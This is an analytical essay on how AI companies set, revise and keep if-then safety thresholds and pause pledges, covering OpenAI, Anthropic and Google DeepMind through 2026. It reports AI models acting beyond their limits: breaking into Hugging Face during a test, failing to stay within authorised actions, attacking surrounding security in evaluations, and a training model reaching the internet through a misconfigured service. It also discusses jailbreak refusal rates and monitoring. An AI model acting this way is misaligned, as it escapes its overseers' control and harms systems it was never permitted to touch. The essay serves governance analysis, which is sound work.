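Restricting access suits a capability that is dangerous in some hands and valuable in others. Hacking is the clearest case, because people who repair software need the same skills as people who attack it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave only a small group of vetted customers access to a specialised model for finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla had begun to release fixes. If OpenAI had kept the model from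 everyone, defenders would have lost a useful tool. But restricted access depends on good vetting, and it doesn't stop anyone from stealing the weights.

Withholding release makes more sense when a company can't tell safe users from dangerous ones, or when the model might cause harm no matter who uses it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, in the autumn of 2026. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Vetting customers would not have solved that problem, because the model could break into a computer system even while doing a harmless task for a trustworthy customer.

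Stopping development addresses dangers that exist even if the company never releases the model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so no decision about release could have prevented the break-in. A state might steal weights that the company can't protect. If the danger is a feedback loop in AI research, withholding the model from customers would not stop the loop inside the company.

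One way to choose a response is to imagine that the company releases nothing for a year. If that would remove the danger, restricting or withholding the model is enough. Otherwise, the company needs better security, better control of the model, or a halt.

Halting development still leaves the existing model on the company's computers. Karnofsky's rule against storing a model that the developer can't protect would apply to that model, but OpenAI's Critical rule stops only further development. A company that halts because it fears theft would also have to improve its security quickly or delete the weights.

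### Astra and the text of the framework

The main test of these rules so far began on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion the night before. The company tightened security around the model with isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

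OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work with Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, and began to release the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company has "ever broadly deployed". At first, only a small group of testers got its most advanced cyber functions.

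The table compares these steps with the April 2025 framework.

| What OpenAI did | What the framework says | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August: tightened security and paused some work | Models that have reached Critical, or that OpenAI forecasts will, need extra safeguards during development | Yes |
| 7 to 28 August: continued some training and testing of Astra | At Critical, halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard | Unclear |
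| 28 August: restarted the largest run | The same | Yes, if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard |
| 1 September: confirmed the Critical level | OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached this level | No |
| 3 September: began the release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement |

The second row is unclear for two reasons. The halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and until September OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out. The framework also lets development resume once OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. Read literally, this would let the company resume training after writing a standard but before building anything. Elsewhere, however, the framework requires safeguards that actually reduce the risk during development. OpenAI built new protections and checked its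 research workloads one by one before letting them resume. In its announcements, it described what it built but not what test results would have been too poor for work to continue.

It is clearer that OpenAI failed to update the framework in time, though the company had only written that it "expected" to do so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the document by 18 August, but the 1 September announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI therefore judged its first Critical model by rules it had planned to replace before such a model existed.

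The case for release rested partly on two results. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks that included a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

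A refusal rate of 91.5 percent is a big improvement but would not be enough alone, because a user who made eight independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI adds classifiers that look for misuse, stricter limits for accounts that seem risky, and monitors that can stop the model mid-task. A determined attacker would have to get past all of these, and nobody outside the company can calculate from the published figures how often one would succeed.

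A tripwire is supposed to make a company act before something goes wrong. The events of August 2026 are weaker evidence for tripwires than they first appear, because OpenAI's two-week pause in training followed the break-in at Hugging Face. The tripwire led to the narrower measures of 7 August, which stopped only work that fell short of the new security requirements. An incident also caused OpenAI's next broad stop. On 20 September, a model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家, 2026).

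Some critics thought OpenAI had missed an earlier threshold crossing. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought it looked "awfully like" a model involved in the break-in met the Critical definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported that view. If they were right, the halt should have begun in July. But OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Under the framework, the company uses its "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide when a model has crossed a threshold, so its critics could only ask it to explain its decision.

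OpenAI has since proposed checks that don't depend on a model crossing a threshold. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. The ideal would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear companies make. Checking every run could catch a dangerous model that nobody has recognised as Critical, but it would also delay runs that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, so for now they are a weaker commitment than a promise to halt.

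### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Companies can more easily promise to halt when a halt seems far away. Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate protections. It removed that language in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI (Williams and Freund, 2026), points out that Anthropic changed what it promised to do about more capable models but didn't weaken any protections it already had.

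The policy now has one list of what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to keep out thieves working for states moved to the second list. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from demanding standards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from lower standards and raises them if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead.

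Anthropic's unilateral promises are fairly modest. It will keep its ASL-3 protections, and it will describe the capabilities of any model that could carry out high-stakes sabotage and how it monitors that model. For automated AI research, it will pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan whose goals it calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had reached its threshold for AI research. Under the policy as it stood in February, the main consequence of crossing that threshold was that Anthropic would pursue goals it could revise.

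Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests could no longer show that a model's biological risks were low but couldn't show that they were high either, and this "zone of ambiguity" made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some of the protections for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build alone. For example, Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

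Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he takes significant responsibility for the change and says he had pushed for it for about a year. He thinks the old policy worked well when its goals were difficult but achievable. For example, it got many teams to cooperate on defences against jailbreaks, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. But the goals for the next level seemed so far out of reach that people had little reason to plan for them. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing that level's thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build the protections in that time without a pause that might last years.

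He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because the opposite conclusion could have required a halt that badly damaged the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But any if-then commitment creates this pressure when a company tests its own models and reaching a threshold would harm it. A smaller penalty for reaching the threshold might produce more honest tests. Having someone else run the tests would also help, without weakening the company's commitment.

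Karnofsky denies that unilateral pauses were ever a core goal of these policies. The original proposal that he helped METR develop had an escape clause for developers whose rivals did not pause, and so did Anthropic's policy. According to Williams and Freund, the clause in the first version of Anthropic's policy applied only in an "extreme emergency", while the second version let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

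Many people had understood the promise differently. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) treats the change as a question of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to proceed when it would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, said he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy, according to a quotation in the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's essay.

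Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. That concession matters more than the escape clause in the footnote, because governments and employees made decisions based on what they thought the company had promised, and few of them noticed the clause. A company that wants the freedom to continue if its rivals do should say so in the same sentence as its promise to pause.

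Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, partly because a pause would credibly signal danger and could push others to act. A report calling the risk unacceptable would have less effect if the company continued anyway. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the reports and roadmaps that Anthropic added. They ended up more positive because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow.

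### Whether pausing alone reduces the danger

The argument about competition depends on a comparison that a short formula makes clearer. Let A be the yearly harm expected from a careful company's model if it continues without adequate protections. A pause prevents only a share s of that harm, because some attackers will switch to a rival's model. The pause may also cause extra harm R, if less careful companies take the lead and the careful one has less influence on research and policy. Pausing alone reduces total harm when

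s × A > R.

Suppose, using invented figures, that A is $2 billion and half the attackers would switch, so a pause prevents $1 billion of harm. Pausing is still worthwhile on safety grounds if the company's lost influence adds $0.5 billion of harm, but it makes things worse if that loss adds $1.5 billion. Rivals continuing is a reason not to pause only if they add more harm than the pause prevents.

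R could be negative if a pause alarmed governments or other companies enough to make them more careful. Karnofsky thinks this is unlikely while the evidence of danger is ambiguous. He expects that a company that paused then would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm, and that some rivals not far behind would see the pause as an opportunity. Williams and Freund are more hopeful that others would take a pause as a warning. Anthropic's announcement gives no estimate of R. A company has an obvious interest in believing that its lead makes the world safer, so someone else should estimate R.

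OpenAI's framework has a narrower clause for the same problem. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It also has to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

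The requirement to stay ahead of the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still allows large cuts in protections. Suppose protections range from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 9, and a rival releases a similar model at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still satisfy that condition. The limit on cuts therefore has to come mostly from the requirement not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that requirement. Anthropic's version 3.0, by contrast, has a clause that can raise protections. If a competitor has more effective protections that cost about the same, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them.

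OpenAI, whose framework still had a halt clause, slowed down in August, showing that a company can accept some delay. Anthropic, which had dropped its pledge to halt, did not slow down that month. It said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

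These delays were short, and OpenAI's pause covered only part of its work. A company that pauses for longer falls much further behind. If capability doubles every four months, a rival that keeps working improves by about 8 percent during a two-week pause. In six weeks it improves by 27 percent, and in a year it becomes eight times as capable. In February, Karnofsky had written that he didn't believe any leading company would unilaterally slow down "by a significant amount" because of such a policy. The August delay didn't prove him wrong, since it was brief and an incident caused much of it. It also provides very little evidence about whether a company would stop for a year.

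OpenAI complained that pausing had hurt its competitive position and that it had paused without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a solution that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed late in the year. Companies would share a set of capability limits, and each would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models exceeded one. This would be an if-then commitment for the whole industry, so careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage for keeping it.

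To share a limit, companies need a common way to measure their models against it. OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and enforcement is what voluntary commitments most obviously lack.

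### What the law and outside reviewers add

According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to publish safety frameworks. All three fall well short of specifying when companies must halt. Karnofsky thinks regulators haven't come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or pauses, partly because they prefer to require what companies already do.

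Such laws can still change what happens when a company breaks a commitment. In February 2026, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported the claim and noted that such commitments are now legally binding in California. Two years earlier, the claim would have threatened only OpenAI's reputation.

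A fine has to be large to change a company's decision about a pause. Suppose a delay would cost a company $1 billion, and a regulator would have a 20 percent chance of proving that the company had broken its commitment (both figures are invented). A company that cares only about money would keep the commitment only if the penalty were more than $5 billion. Vague wording raises the penalty needed because it makes a breach harder to prove. If OpenAI's critics couldn't establish in July that its models were Critical, a court might have had difficulty too.

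Holding companies to their commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less, or to move commitments to a different document. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. In May, OpenAI published a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), and said that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new framework covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from evading oversight.

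The most demanding promise OpenAI had to keep in August concerned a model it had not yet released. If only the newer document is enforceable, much of that promise may not be legally binding. The Midas Project appears to think the Preparedness Framework is binding too. Until a court decides, a company that stops development at a Critical threshold may be doing so voluntarily.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit comes after the harm, so it can't replace a tripwire, but it may make other companies expect worse consequences for ignoring one.

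The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to independent assessments of their safety controls, but it is voluntary, so it adds no legal penalty. OpenAI has since arranged for four organisations to work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Depending on their task, the assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible.

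With that access, an outsider could check whether a company had paused the work it said it paused, which nobody could do from the August announcements. The assessors' announced job is to examine and report, and OpenAI still decides whether training continues. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026), the company asked governments to enact safety and security requirements. It also asked them to combine their own interventions with collective action by the companies to set the pace of development.

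Outside reviewers have criticised more than one framework for relying on the company's own judgement. The assessment of Google DeepMind's version 3.1 raised this problem, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework". Anthropic's version 3.0 guarantees an independent review of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. "Highly capable" is a very high bar, roughly a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields that matter for international security. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding promises Anthropic could make without waiting for its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level.

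## Changing a threshold after it has been published

The companies that judge whether a model has crossed a threshold can also change the threshold, and they have always said they would. OpenAI described its 2023 framework as a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its policy. Karnofsky expected tripwires to start as educated guesses that companies would refine as they learned. He thought companies should set them without waiting for a thorough analysis, since they were already building stronger models without one.

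Companies need to be able to revise their thresholds, because some of their original guesses will be bad. But a commitment that a company can change whenever it likes gives little assurance unless outsiders can tell whether a change corrects a mistake or excuses the company from keeping its promise.

### Good and bad reasons to move a threshold

A threshold depends on beliefs about how a model could cause harm, how much harm happens without it, and how well society can defend itself. A good reason to move the threshold is evidence that one of these beliefs was wrong or is out of date. For example, a trial might show that amateurs keep failing in the laboratory even with an expert's advice, which would justify a higher threshold for giving advice. Evidence can also justify a lower threshold. If large cyberattacks become twice as common for reasons unrelated to AI, a model that increases the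 harm from them by a given multiple adds twice as much harm as before, so the tolerable multiple falls.

Outsiders can check a reason like this. For example, the tripwire for vulnerability discovery has an invented upper limit of 5. If users start to install patches in half the time, each flaw is useful to attackers for half as long, and the limit can rise to 10 without any extra harm. A company that wants to raise the limit to 7 because its new model scores 6.5 would have to show that patching times have fallen by about 29 percent. If they haven't, only the model has changed, and its score is not evidence of how much harm a model with that score would do.

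Higher costs are a borderline reason to change a threshold. Protections that turn out to be far more expensive than expected may no longer be worth having at the old threshold. But the company both pays and estimates those costs, so it has an incentive to estimate high.

Changing a threshold just before a launch is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. Vague wording causes trouble only when a model gets close to the threshold, so honest revisions will also tend to come shortly before launches.

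### What the companies changed

The table lists the main changes to thresholds since 2024, using the companies' own reasons.

| Company and date | Change | Stated reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Raised: a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help now leads to more tests, not automatically to ASL-3 protections | The level first chosen didn't need those protections | A week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
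| Anthropic, October 2024 | Added: a threshold for AI research | Fast advances could outpace the company's ability to assess risks | The same |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Split: AI research became two thresholds. Added: weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Dropped: persuasion. Made more exact: the novice's baseline became the tools of 2021 | A sharper focus on the risks that matter most | A day before o3 |
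| Anthropic, April 2026 | Made more exact: the test for faster AI research | To reflect what the company had meant | Five days before Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Made more exact, and arguably raised: novel weapons (CB-2) | To track the threat better | About two weeks before Claude Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Narrowed: AI research | Steady progress may not lead to further acceleration | A week before the date by which METR thinks a crossing was plausible |
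| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Added: lower "tracked" levels | To cover significant risks that are less than severe | Before Gemini 4 Argon |

Anthropic's new thresholds mostly covered capabilities that its models were not close to having, while its 2026 changes affected thresholds that its models were approaching. This pattern is consistent with either a company wanting more freedom to continue or one discovering that its wording was unclear.

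The July 2026 change shows how hard the two are to separate. In response to questions, Anthropic decided that the AI research threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it were dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chip shortage would have cut the pace of progress from 1 to 0.5, but AI doubles it, so the pace stays at 1. Anthropic argues that this trend may simply continue, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. This reason is about the threat model, so it is the right kind. But if the shortage ended, the pace would jump to 2 with no earlier warning from the tripwire.

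Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months after narrowing its wording, which is some evidence that the company hadn't changed it to avoid a crossing. Its response to the crossing may be a better test. Zinner reports that Anthropic is still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, it is also considering updating its policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. The update could make the policy stricter, but it would change the consequences of a threshold Anthropic has already crossed.

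Anthropic has dropped one of its two AI research thresholds from 2025, the one for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The current policy keeps only the more demanding threshold, for replacing or dramatically accelerating whole teams, though Anthropic now says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. Anthropic explains most revisions in some detail in the policy's change log, but the entry for the comprehensive rewrite of February 2026, which also dropped the pledge to pause, is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate post.

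A company can also keep the threshold and weaken the safeguards it triggers. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. It argued that the weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That is a reasonable argument about likelihood, but a single employee who published the weights could give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic had also known for some time that it would soon need to meet the standard, so it should have published the change well before relying on it.

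In September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced a measurable threshold, a tenfold cut in the cost of cyberattacks, with one that requires an estimate of harm, but in 2026 it added levels that trigger a response sooner. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September the company also raised its security requirements for three types of dangerous capability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a few weeks later, lists separate assessments of the model's weapons capabilities against the critical and tracked levels. These changes came close to a launch but mostly made the framework stricter.

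### OpenAI's dropped category and unfinished rewrite

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it would instead handle the risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by monitoring for violations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found only one technical explanation in the new rules, that tracked harms must be "instantaneous or irremediable". He objected that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems.

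Terms of service can deal with a campaign that uses ChatGPT to write leaflets, but they do much less about a model that can talk employees into switching off its safeguards, which is one reason Karnofsky wanted a tripwire for persuasion. OpenAI changed its criteria for what to track, and persuasion no longer met them. It gave no evidence that this kind of persuasion had become less likely or less dangerous. When Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI out-persuaded elite debaters, the Preparedness Framework had no persuasion threshold to compare that result with.

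Persuasion has partly returned since then. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets new legal requirements and includes risk tiers for "harmful manipulation". A company that voluntarily drops a threshold may therefore have to restore some version of it for regulators.

The 2025 revision also appeared to loosen the rule for releasing models. Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with suitable precautions. But the old scores took safeguards into account and the new ones don't, so some of the apparent change comes from redefining the risk levels. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, which gave readers reason to suspect that OpenAI had also relaxed its standards.

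The 2023 framework had a separate category for dangers that nobody had yet identified. Since 2025, OpenAI's approach has been to revise the framework once someone identifies a new danger. This makes later revisions more important, and the approach works only if they come quickly enough.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change its framework to combine its safeguards across training and deployment, and to better reflect the abilities of future models. These were good reasons, because the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a model could do damage before its release. But OpenAI gave them when Astra might already have reached the Critical level. No finished rewrite seems to have appeared by early December. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before internal use and again before release. Those reviews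 may be more useful than the old thresholds, but outsiders can't tell from them what result would stop a model.

A threshold can also move when a company reinterprets the text without changing it, which leaves no entry in a log of changes. After GPT-5.3-Codex reached High for cybersecurity in February 2026, critics argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that these were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which the model had not shown. Both readings may have been possible, but OpenAI chose between them after it had a model that the stricter one would have covered.

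### Commitments that nobody made in 2020

Some critics want AI companies to honour commitments they never wrote down. They argue that if people had drafted if-then commitments in 2020, they would have promised to pause if an AI showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and development has continued. The critics say companies should therefore act as if they had made the promise, and pause at least until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and those protections are in place. In their view, whether a model strictly crossed the imagined threshold matters little, because companies should stop when a model looks potentially dangerous.

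No company ever committed to these thresholds, and whoever writes them today already knows what models went on to do. Suppose people in 2020 would have proposed 20 thresholds, and models have since crossed 5 of them. Anyone who now remembers only those 5 will conclude that companies ignored every warning, even though models haven't reached the other 15.

The example also doesn't name a harm. "What looks like deception" covers both a chatbot that falsely claims to have finished a coding task and a model that misleads its developers to escape their control. Karnofsky's criteria would require an account of who gets hurt and how badly. The "then" half is also flawed because safety researchers disagree about a great deal, so a pause that lasts until they agree might never end.

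Still, the argument is right about one danger, which is that people get used to each new capability, and something that would have alarmed them in 2020 may look ordinary by the time it arrives. The rule of acting when nobody can exclude danger is also close to what Anthropic and OpenAI did with their borderline models in 2025. A warning sign can be a good reason to investigate even if it isn't tied to a specific harm.

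The thresholds that companies published are a fairer test of written commitments, and they show a mixed record that readers can check. In 2023, OpenAI set a threshold at "meaningfully improved assistance" that lets anyone with basic training create a weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. By 2026, a model had apparently reached a threshold much like OpenAI's, and both companies had added protections for this threat. On persuasion and self-copying, however, the companies removed or raised the threshold instead.

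### A procedure for honest revision

A company that wants to change a threshold should publish the old text next to the new one, with the reason and the evidence for it. A reason such as "to better track the threat model of concern" is too general to check. The company should say which belief changed, for example its estimate of how often novices fail or how fast users install patches. Anthropic already does some of this for its safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the full text of a completed goal, its target date, and the dates when the company set, met and removed it. A similar archive for thresholds should also include official interpretations, such as OpenAI's reading of "in conjunction with".

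The company should then report how its current models, and the strongest one it has in training, score under both the old and new wording. This would have been useful for CB-2. The executive summary of the Mythos 5.1 document says, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of the threshold, but it assesses the model only against the new wording, and a model could fall short of that while meeting the old one. If a model is below the threshold under both versions, the revision has no immediate effect and people can debate it calmly. If the model has crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the company should keep the old protections until someone else has approved the change.

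Whoever decides on a change to a published threshold should not work for the team that wants to release the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate body of trustees. This is better than letting the developers decide, but the board is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports would suit this job better, because they exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company and any team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with companies like it.

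Only changes that loosen a threshold should need outside approval, because waiting for approval could be dangerous when a company has just discovered that a threshold is too high. A company may call a loosening a clarification. Anthropic described its April 2026 update as mostly clarification, although it acknowledged some substantive changes to the AI research threshold. Whatever the company calls a change, it should count as loosening if some plausible model would cross the old threshold but not the new one.

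A looser threshold should also apply only to models whose training starts after the company publishes it. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its framework on or before the day it takes effect, so it could loosen a threshold without advance notice. At the current pace, the wait for the next model would be short. The documents for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 are dated ten weeks apart, so a company with a sound reason for loosening a threshold would keep unnecessary protections on one model for a few months.
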